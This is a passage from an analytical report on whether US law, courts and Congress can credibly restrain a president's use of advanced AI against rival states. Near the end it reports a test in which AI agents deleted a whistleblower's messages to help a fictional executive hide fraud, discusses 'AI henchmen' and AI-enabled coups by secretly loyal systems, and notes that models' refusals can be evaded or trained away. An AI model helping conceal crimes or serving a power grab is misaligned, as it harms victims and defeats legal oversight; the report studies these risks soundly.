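Lower courts have had more trouble getting the administration to comply. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* examined more than 160 lawsuits in which judges had ruled on Trump's policies, and found that in about a third of them opponents accused the administration of flouting the courts. Some judges have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026 the chief federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that he said immigration authorities had violated in 74 cases since the start of the year.

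Judges can punish officials for contempt of court, but the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department, and a president can pardon criminal contempt. Trump pardoned an Arizona sheriff, Joe Arpaio, for it in 2017.

### Time and information

On March 15, 2025, Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. The planes kept going, and the men spent four months there. Boasberg later found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, but appeals judges repeatedly halted the proceedings.

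The courts were faster the next time. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19, the Supreme Court stopped the removal of more Venezuelans from northern Texas, hours after their lawyers asked it to. So judges can act overnight, but these lawyers knew who was in danger and roughly when the planes would leave. Nobody outside the government would know the target or timing of a secret AI operation, and the attack might take minutes.

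People who favor an active role for judges can point out that courts already handle secrets. Since 1978 a special court has met in secret to review applications for intelligence surveillance, and ordinary judges see classified evidence in spying and terrorism trials. Judges also need less military expertise to decide whether a statute forbids an AI system to launch missiles than to decide whether a particular attack is wise. The prospect of a ruling may restrain presidents even when nobody sues. Jackson observed that past administrations usually avoided acting on their broadest claims in ways that would provoke a test in court.

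Sceptics reply that judges know only what the executive tells them and fear being responsible for a disaster. In *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld an order that removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Researchers discovered only decades later that government lawyers had withheld an intelligence report that undercut the military's case. Even Justice Jackson, who dissented, wrote that military decisions "are not susceptible of intelligent judicial appraisal". He thought judges should refuse to approve the order even though they could not judge whether the danger was real.

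The sceptics are probably right that courts would not stop a short, secret attack on another country, because it would be over before a judge heard of it. Courts have a better chance of restraining anything that takes months and involves many people, such as installing AI in a nuclear command system, though someone may have to reveal it first. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, and the special surveillance court secretly approved the program from 2006. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized it.

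## How do emergency powers and executive decisions defeat legal limits?

A president who wants to escape an AI law may not need to defy it openly. Congress has given presidents many emergency powers, and government lawyers decide what a national security law means unless a judge considers the question. Presidents can also keep an operation secret or assign it to people the law doesn't cover. Presidents of both parties have used such methods.

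### Emergencies that are easy to declare and hard to end

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, and the act doesn't define what an emergency is. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration unlocks, including powers to freeze Americans' assets and to take over communications facilities. Nearly 100 provisions require only the declaration, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

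The president has to name the powers used, and an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*). Presidents routinely renew emergencies. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in June 2026 (Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*).

The National Emergencies Act originally let majorities in both chambers of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that didn't go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled out such resolutions in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a House vote to deport a man whom immigration officials had allowed to stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to fit the ruling, so ending an emergency over the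 president's veto now takes two-thirds of both chambers.

In 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall after Congress had refused him the money, and said at the time, "I didn't need to do this." Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed the resolution both times (POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*). The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the first veto, with 248 members in favor and 181 against. Under the 1976 rules, the first resolution would have ended the emergency.

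By February 2025, members of the U.S. Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). That resolution, which Joe Biden signed, ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. One bill introduced in Congress would make a declaration lapse after 20 session days unless Congress approved it. This would shift the need to win votes from an emergency's opponents to the president.

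The emergency law presidents have used most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets them block transactions and freeze property to deal with a threat from abroad. They had declared 69 emergencies under it by January 2024, and 39 were still in effect (Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). This act should worry a foreign government most, because its targets are mostly foreign. In 2025 Trump used emergency powers to penalize Brazil for prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. A president could probably use the same act to cut a country off from American AI services, even while keeping a promise not to attack anyone with AI.

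However, declaring an emergency only lets a president use powers that Congress has already granted. It doesn't suspend other laws, so a flat ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would still apply. The crisis clause in the Senate committee's AI rules is more dangerous because it is part of the rules, and a president could invoke it without declaring an emergency.

A president who loses one power may also turn to another. After losing the IEEPA tariff case, Trump imposed a 10% surcharge on imports under a provision of a 1974 trade law that no president had used before (*Section 122 Tariffs* (2026)). A rival's lawyers would therefore have to study much more than the AI law to know what a president could do.

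### What counts as "hostilities"?

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends American forces into "hostilities," which the resolution doesn't define, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw the forces after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely, unless Congress authorizes the operation.

In March 2011 Barack Obama joined an air campaign in Libya, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's top lawyer thought the law required him to stop or scale back. Obama sided with other advisers, including Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. Koh told senators that the campaign didn't amount to hostilities because there were no American troops on the ground, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely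 to escalate, and most American flights weren't dropping bombs. The campaign continued until October.

Later administrations added further arguments, and most of them would suit an AI attack well:

| Operation | Administration's argument | Similar argument for an AI attack |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | American forces faced little danger | No American was near the target |
| Missile strikes on Syria, 2018 | Too limited in scope and length to be a war | It was over in minutes |
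| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | They served national interests and helped defend Israel | It protected an ally |
| Attacks on suspected drug boats, from 2025 | Drones struck from too far away for the crews to endanger Americans | Machines did the fighting |
| Capture of Venezuela's president, January 2026 | Soldiers were supporting an arrest, in an operation too small to be a war | It supported law enforcement |
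| War with Iran, 2026 | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities before the 60 days ran out | The attack has stopped |

Patell and Guest warn that even a 2014 reform bill could fail to cover an AI attack. The bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A software attack that took an afternoon might meet neither condition. The 60-day limit would not constrain it either, because there would be nothing left to withdraw.

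The executive's reasoning does set some limits. The 2018 opinion on Syria treats the risk of escalation as a reason to involve Congress, and government lawyers would struggle to call an attack on a nuclear power limited if they expected retaliation. But they would rely on the president's own advisers to estimate that risk. If the advisers predicted that a surprise attack would prevent retaliation, the same test could favor acting without Congress.

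### Signing a law while reserving the right to ignore it

In 2005, after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Senator John McCain proposed banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, anywhere in the world. The Senate voted 90 to 9 for the ban, which became part of the Detainee Treatment Act. The ban is a useful comparison for AI restraint because Congress was limiting what the president could do to foreigners abroad.

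President George W. Bush signed the act on December 30 but added a statement that the executive branch would interpret the ban consistently with his authority as commander in chief. This left him room to argue in some future case that the ban couldn't bind him, though he didn't announce that he would break it.

The lawyers' later interpretation probably weakened the act more than the statement did. In July 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the CIA could use six harsh interrogation techniques, including prolonged sleep deprivation, without violating the act. Obama set that advice aside in 2009. The act also restricted Guantánamo Bay prisoners' access to the courts, which left many of the people it protected with little means of enforcing it.

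Signing statements don't always lead to disobedience. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, examined 19 provisions to which Bush had objected. Agencies had carried out 10 as written and failed to do so for 6, and the other 3 hadn't been triggered. The auditors couldn't tell whether the statements had caused the failures.

A rival can at least read a president's signing statement before deciding whether to trust an AI law. If the president objected on the basis of the commander-in-chief power, the rival should assume the president might not keep the promise in a war. A statement without objections would be less informative, because the next president could still object.

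### Operations that Congress barely hears about

Covert action is an attempt to influence events in another country while hiding the American role, a definition that could easily cover a secret AI attack. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code requires the president to approve each covert action and normally to inform the House and Senate intelligence committees before it begins. The committees can object to a covert action but can't veto it.

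The exceptions make even this notice unreliable. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can limit it to the Gang of Eight (the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the intelligence committees). The president can also skip advance notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". After 180 days, the president can keep restricting the information by telling the Gang of Eight that the circumstances persist. Patell and Guest point out that the wider committees might never find out.

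The law required "timely" notice to Congress, but when Ronald Reagan approved the Iran arms sales in January 1986, he ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of them about ten months later. The Office of Legal Counsel then advised that a president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give notice. Congress rewrote the rules in 1991 but kept the "timely" wording.

The military has separate ways to keep secrets. A 2018 law treats its clandestine cyber operations as traditional military activities, which fall outside the covert action rules. The Pentagon also keeps its most sensitive technology in special access programs. For a "waived" program, the secretary of defense can leave information out of the usual reports and share it only with the senior members and a few staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest expect that new weapons developed with powerful AI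 could end up in special access programs and suggest barring waivers for them.

Legislators who do hear about a secret program may be unable to respond. After a restricted briefing on warrantless wiretapping in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the program because secrecy rules barred him from consulting staff or lawyers. The program continued. A rival reading these rules would conclude that perhaps eight members of Congress would know about a covert AI attack beforehand, and that none of them could stop it alone.

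### Working around the Boland amendments

Officials can also follow a law's wording while doing what Congress meant to prevent. Between 1982 and 1984, Congress passed the Boland amendments, a series of limits on aid to Nicaragua's contra rebels. The first barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of" overthrowing Nicaragua's government. The Reagan administration kept funding the contras and said its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador.

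In 1983 Congress capped aid to the contras at $24 million. In October 1984 it passed a ban that covered the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". The White House staff who kept the contras supplied worked for the National Security Council, and in 1985 a lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board advised that the ban didn't apply to the council. Congress's investigators later rejected that reading.

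Much of the money came from other governments. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million. The sultan of Brunei sent $10 million, but it went to a stranger because the Americans had supplied the wrong Swiss account number.

The proposed AI rules have similar loopholes. They bind only the Pentagon, so the CIA, an ally or a private company could run a system instead. A ban on using AI for the purpose of coercion might also fail if officials could describe an operation as counterterrorism.

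### The government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

In June 2026 the executive branch used its power over exports to take two AI models off the market. Earlier that month, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes this framework as voluntary and states that it does not authorize a mandatory license.

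On June 12, ten days after that order, Anthropic received a directive to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reasons. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the problem minor and said other models shared it.

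The government didn't publish the Anthropic export controls directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such notices about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from the usual review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company would have trouble challenging them. Commerce dropped the license requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

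By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to press reports. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now decides when companies may release their best models, although Congress never authorized this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls the voluntary program an involuntary approval system.

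A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Two other people told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organizations could use the newest models. The government reportedly finished its framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

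The government's treatment of the two companies' models in June can fairly be called "licensing". It's less clear whether a permanent licensing system exists, because OpenAI received a request rather than an order and outsiders can't read the framework. The executive order's disclaimer provides less protection than it seems to. It only bars using one section of the order to justify licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore issue its directive without violating the order.

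The directive legally targeted foreigners, who had no say in it. A president could use the same power to deny AI to another country during a dispute, and none of the proposed military AI laws covers this form of coercion. The case shows that the executive can restrain AI quickly when it wants to, but it lifted this restraint 18 days later with another letter.

### Does law limit presidents, or only politics?

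Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that Congress and the courts can't control a modern president by law. Both lack the information and speed to manage a crisis, so they give the executive broad powers, as Congress did after the September 11 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis. Posner and Vermeule think elections and public opinion still limit presidents enough to prevent dictatorship. They also expect presidents who need public trust to limit themselves, for example by appointing members of the other party or accepting an independent commission.

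If they are right, a foreign government should pay less attention to the text of an AI law than to what American voters would tolerate. That would give a rival little reassurance, since foreigners can't vote and the survey experiments found at most a modest penalty for breaking a promise of restraint.

Richard Pildes (2012) objects that law and politics are hard to separate. Voters and officials often judge a president's actions partly by whether they are legal, so breaking a law can hurt a president politically even if no court enforces it. This helps explain why presidents redefine "hostilities" instead of ignoring the War Powers Resolution.

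Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg challenge Posner and Vermeule more directly in *The Bound Executive* (2021). They compared how countries responded to COVID-19 and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often constrained national executives. In April 2020, for example, Malawi's High Court blocked a national lockdown. The same month, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service couldn't keep tracking infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it, which parliament did that July.

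This is good evidence that emergencies don't automatically defeat legal limits. But the pandemic measures were public, lasted for months and affected people who could vote and sue. An AI attack on another country might have none of those features.

The wording of emergency rules also seems to matter. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared them around the world. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they studied what happened after natural disasters. More people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They hadn't expected the extra deaths, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

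These are correlations, and countries that give their leaders generous emergency powers may differ in other ways. The data also measure harm at home rather than broken promises to other states. Still, they give a rival state reason to distrust an AI law with a broad emergency exception, even if the government that wrote it was sincere.

The United States is unusual because its constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress could therefore narrow most of the president's emergency powers by ordinary statute, though it would probably need a president willing to sign the bill. Even a new statute might not be enough, because Goitein points out that Trump has also claimed emergency powers found in neither the Constitution nor any statute.

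## Does a growing AI advantage weaken these restraints?

A growing advantage would probably weaken these restraints in two ways. The larger a state's lead, the more it could gain by breaking its promise. The AI behind that lead could also replace some of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a president now needs. Patell and Guest analyze the first effect with a formal model, which can also be used to work out how much risk a rival would accept before attacking.

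### A promise in three steps

The leading state in the model is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained state would gain nothing by dominating its rival, while an aggressive one would gain a lot. The leader knows which type it is, but the rival doesn't. The game then has three steps:

1. The leader promises restraint and chooses how large a penalty it will suffer if it breaks the promise.
2. The rival sees the penalty and decides whether to start a preventive war.
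3. If there is no war, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Each side loses c in a war. If the leader gets its advantage and leaves the rival alone, both score zero. If the leader uses the advantage against the rival, the leader gains V_D minus the penalty m, and the rival loses V_B, which is more than c.

A hand-tying penalty m restrains an aggressive state only if m is at least V_D, the state's gain from breaking its promise. If an aggressive leading state would gain 60, a penalty of 50 still leaves it 10 ahead, so it breaks the promise. With a penalty of 60 or more, it has no reason to.

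The rival can't learn the leader's type from the promise, because both types would normally make it. If an aggressive leader refuses the penalty for breaking the promise, the rival attacks and the leader loses, say, 20 in the war. If the leader accepts the penalty, it can always get at least zero by keeping its word.

Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive leader fears losing its lead. Suppose that leaving the advantage unused would make this leader 25 worse off, because it expects the rival to catch up. With a penalty of 85, using the advantage would also make it 25 worse off. Fighting now would make it only 20 worse off, so it refuses the penalty. The rival then knows that the leader is aggressive, but the result is war.

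Accepting a loss up front doesn't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one either. An aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 80, the 60 it hopes to gain plus the 20 it saves by avoiding war. A restrained leader would accept a loss of only up to 20, so it would give up first.

### How much risk would a rival accept?

The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the gain once the leading state has its advantage, and by then the penalty may no longer matter to that state. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Their type shift problem is the risk that a restrained state turns aggressive in the meantime. No official has ever held as much power as this advantage would give, so a rival may assume the worst about how anyone would use it.

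If p is the chance of a turn to aggression and V_B is what the rival would lose under domination, the rival expects to lose p times V_B by waiting. It holds back only if this is no more than c, the loss from war, so p must be at most c divided by V_B. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it tolerates up to a 20% chance of aggression.

Suppose that each election carries a 10% chance of an aggressive successor:

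| Elections while the rival is vulnerable | Chance of at least one aggressive successor | Rival's expected loss from waiting | Rival's choice if war costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | Waits |
| 2 | 19% | 19 | Waits |
| 3 | 27% | 27 | Attacks |

If the rival expects to be vulnerable through three elections, it attacks now, even if it is certain that the current president is sincere.

The calculation assumes that an aggressive successor would use the advantage. If the penalty were larger than any president's possible gain, the rival wouldn't care who won the elections. A domestic law would therefore solve both problems if it could stop an aggressive president, but it wouldn't solve either if it only worked on presidents who respect it.

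The 20% threshold also depends heavily on how much the rival expects to lose by fighting. If it expected nuclear retaliation and put that loss at 80, it would tolerate an 80% chance of aggression. If it could secretly sabotage American data centers and expected to lose only 5, it would tolerate a 5% chance. The option of sabotage with such a small expected loss could make a conflict more likely even if American intentions stayed the same.

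### Larger gains and smaller penalties

Suppose a president who broke an AI law had a 50% chance of facing a penalty worth 80. The expected penalty is 40, which deters a breach while the gain from it is 30, but not once the gain reaches 60. If AI then halved the chance of enforcement, the expected penalty would fall to 20, too little to deter even the smaller breach.

A state's gain from dominating others may not grow as fast as its AI lead. The gain is how much better off the state would be than if it lived peacefully with the same technology. Patell and Guest point out that a country with powerful AI could outgrow its rivals without attacking them, and might value being admired more than being feared. They still doubt that this would be enough to make a promise credible.

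They also consider penalties that don't depend on voters or courts. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But the United States might be able to capture the chips during the attack, and it might have so many others by then that losing these would matter little.

### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

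Laws restrain a president partly because people can refuse to break them. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right of unclear extent to refuse them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when AI agents do these jobs. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its boss and takes the law into account only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble.

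Officers who fear prison may refuse to commit a crime for a president unless the president promises them pardons, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI henchman. The threat of a lawsuit may not either. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden denies an inmate medicine, which ruins the inmate's eyesight. The inmate can sue a human warden under the main civil rights statute, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI, because the statute covers only a "person".

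Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar argument to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to take over a country have always needed many others to help them, or at least not to resist. A small group could need far fewer people if it controlled AI systems that were loyal to a single leader or had secret loyalties, or if it alone had access to the most capable systems.

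The same change would weaken the restraints on autocrats. In Myerson's model, a ruler keeps his promises to his captains because they can remove him. A ruler whose captains were machines would not need to pay them or fear that they would remove him.

Current AI systems don't reliably refuse criminal orders. *I must delete the evidence* (April 2026) tested AI agents in a scenario where a company's chief executive wants to suppress evidence of fraud and violence against a whistleblower. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the alarm about a possibly injured employee in the basement. Other agents deleted the whistleblower's messages, in some cases after reasoning explicitly about the crime. A fictional company is very different from a military command, but the test shows that an agent can recognize a crime and still help to hide it.

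For a foreign government, though, losing the safeguard of human refusal may matter little. Officers seldom refuse orders to attack foreigners, and people carried out the boat strikes that killed 234. A rival probably benefits more from people's ability to reveal what a government is doing. A Lebanese magazine learned of the Iran arms sales, and Edward Snowden exposed the phone records program, because many people knew about those operations. An AI operation might involve so few people that nobody who objected would hear of it.

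### Faster action with fewer people

Speed most weakens a law that lets the president act until Congress objects. If the law requires Congress to consent first, a slow Congress protects the rival. But faster weapons would also give presidents a better excuse for not waiting. If an enemy's AI could disable American defenses within minutes, Congress would have good reason to let the president respond without a vote, and perhaps to let software respond without the president. The rival would then have to trust the government not to use that exception for a first strike.

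Using force without troops can fall outside the wording of war-powers law, and it also makes fighting less politically damaging. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen suggest that drones could replace many military personnel and algorithms could replace intelligence officers. They welcome this because the country could shrink its military and defense budget without losing combat power.

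The CSIS paper's title calls for "restraint", meaning a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad, not a promise to leave a weaker rival alone. That policy can conflict with such a promise. If the military costs less, Congress has less control over it through spending, and if it has fewer soldiers, fewer families have a reason to object to a war. Both changes would also make it easier for a later president to drop the policy CSIS recommends.

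### Would the advantage be decisive, and would it last?

The example with elections assumes that the United States will certainly get a decisive advantage. A real rival would be much less sure. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will get one, for a combined chance of 30%. With the earlier costs, the rival would hold back even if it saw a 66% chance that the United States would use the advantage against it. Patell and Guest argue that modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

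The reassurance also only needs to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. If that takes two elections instead of three, the risk in the earlier example stays at 19% and there is no war. But a temporary lead gives an aggressive president a reason to use it before it disappears.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr doubts that there will be one decisive moment. He expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and to help much more in some fields than in others. People would still need to test discoveries and build weapons, so many of the benefits could take years to appear.

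Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, and they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike.

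If he is right about the targets, the rival should tolerate more risk. Suppose the rival loses 20 by attacking and has only an even chance of stopping the American program. With a 30% chance of aggression, its expected loss is 30 if it waits and 35 if it attacks, because an attack adds the loss of 20 and leaves half the original danger. The chance of aggression above which attacking is the better choice rises from 20% to 40%, assuming that a failed attack doesn't make the United States more aggressive.

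Gradual progress could still weaken these restraints. An advantage in one field could be enough if it let a state find and disable a rival's nuclear forces. Mazarr also accepts that leaders who expect a sudden shift may act on that belief even if it's wrong. If the advantage grows in small steps, a president could become a little more coercive each year without doing anything that Congress or the voters clearly recognized as a breach.

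Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, and that Washington avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. He thinks there is too little trust for promises to work alone, so he relies mainly on resilience, with each country dispersing and protecting its AI infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate. In the model's terms, this lowers what a state could gain from aggression, so a smaller penalty is enough to make it keep its promise.

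In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience over trying to win the AI race or slow it down. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI weapons. But a country that can survive an attack can also survive retaliation, so a leader that becomes much more resilient than its rival comes closer to the decisive advantage the rival fears.

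### Could AI make oversight stronger?

AI could also help the people who enforce the law. In 2003, Senator Rockefeller couldn't consult lawyers or staff about a secret program. A legislator in his position could get legal and technical advice from a secure AI system without telling anyone else the secret. Overseers could use AI to search records that are too long for a small committee staff to read.

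AI's legal ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it to help Congress oversee the executive branch. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But legal analysis also requires access to the facts. If the president decides which records a congressional committee's AI system may see, or gives the executive branch a much better system, AI could leave Congress further behind than it is now.

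### AI that refuses illegal orders

The most ambitious reply is to build the refusal into the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI as one that works loyally for its user but won't carry out an illegal order or use illegal means to carry out a legal one. They would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights, and keep agents out of sensitive government jobs unless testers had shown that they rigorously follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that testers should check whether an agent still obeys the law when told not to.

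Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and reason about them directly, so an agent could in principle follow new laws and court rulings as they appear. OpenAI's published rules for its models already require them to comply with applicable laws.

The argument for designing agents this way is that punishment may not deter them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and that an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that threats have no effect. If the agent treats the law itself as a reason to act, it should obey even when nobody could punish it.

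*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically evaluates the proposal, including its technical feasibility. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved problem, and users have often found ways around models' refusals. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply train the refusals away. A president determined to break the law could order officials to do this, and the safeguard would then depend once again on people, in this case on whether those officials refused.

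Participants in the 2025 workshop objected instead that somebody has to decide how the agent interprets the law, such as by its literal text or by its purpose. An agent that is too rigid could refuse to do things that legislators never meant to prevent. Few disputed that the threat of liability will deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials, which strengthens the case for law-following AI in government.

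Interpreting the law is an even bigger problem when the victim is a foreign state. One option discussed at the workshop is for an agent to judge legality by predicting what a court would decide. An agent asked to help attack another country might correctly predict that American judges would dismiss the case without ruling on whether the attack was legal. If it instead followed the Office of Legal Counsel, it would be relying on the president's own lawyers. Even an agent that always obeyed the law could help a president coerce a rival if no law forbade the coercion.

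Patell and Guest suggest addressing that gap by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. A rival would still need to know that officials hadn't altered the models after inspection, and that no secret data center was running one without the rule. The rule would also have to cover research, because an AI system that refused to attack anyone might still invent a weapon that people could use. It would have to carry over to later models too, since AI systems help build their successors. But making the rule permanent would be dangerous, because developers may need to correct mistakes in a system's goals.

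## How could a law of AI restraint be written to count abroad?

Congress has banned work on particular weapons before, and presidents have mostly obeyed. The closest American precedents are laws on anti-satellite tests (1985), nuclear tests (1992) and low-yield nuclear warheads (1993). New Zealand's nuclear-free zone act of 1987 has outlasted all three. These four laws are the best available evidence on which kinds of wording last, although none of them protected a rival from coercion.

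| Law | What it banned | How long the ban lasted | Compliance | Foreign response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1985 | Spending on anti-satellite tests against objects in space, unless the Soviet Union tested | About three years | Yes, but the Air Force tested against starlight | The Soviet Union kept up a halt it had begun in 1983 |
| US, 1992 | Underground nuclear tests for nine months, then again from October 1996 unless another state tested | The second ban ended in May 1998 | Yes, with no tests since | Most states signed a test ban treaty |
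| US, 1993 | Research and development that could lead to a new warhead under 5 kilotons | Ten years | Apparently yes | Seven governments criticized plans for new weapons in 2003 |
| New Zealand, 1987 | Nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships in its territory | Still in force | Yes | Washington had already suspended its defense commitment |

### A condition outside the president's control

In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to test a missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. The law allowed two tests that fiscal year if President Reagan certified that he was trying to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union, that the tests were necessary and that they were consistent with the ABM Treaty. He sent Congress the certification on August 20 (Reagan Library, 1985), and on September 13 the missile hit a satellite 345 miles up.

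At the end of the year, Congress cut off money for further tests unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a weapon of its own. The condition depended on Soviet conduct, and Reagan couldn't meet it because the Soviet Union wasn't testing. The Air Force hit no more satellites while the ban lasted, but it kept developing the missile, and PLRC describes two tests in 1986 that aimed it at starlight.

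The ban never had secure support. In June 1985 the House backed it by 229 votes to 193, over Reagan's opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House* (1985). In April 1988 a permanent version failed by 205 to 197. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* explains that by then the administration had given up its test plans, discouraged by Congress. The program's estimated cost had also risen more than tenfold, so the ban may not have been the main reason the administration gave them up.

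### A nuclear test ban that India ended

Republican senator Mark Hatfield and Democratic senators Jim Exon and George Mitchell sponsored the 1992 limit on nuclear tests. They attached it to a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state. Bush objected to the limit but signed the bill.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) stopped all U.S. nuclear tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 through 1996, mostly to check safety features, and required the president to report to Congress 90 days before each year's tests. Bill Clinton conducted none of them. The law banned underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

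India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which ended the American test ban after less than 20 months. India wasn't the rival that American nuclear weapons mainly deterred, but under the clause a test by any foreign state ended the ban, and the clause didn't provide for restoring it afterwards.

The United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that later presidents kept the halt as policy, and that laboratories maintain the weapons with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. The country had already conducted 1,054 tests by then, far more than Russia or China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that new American tests would let both catch up. The United States has therefore had good reasons not to test, even without a law.

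The law probably helped produce a treaty. It required the president to plan for a multilateral test ban by September 30, 1996, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature six days earlier. By December 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it isn't in force.

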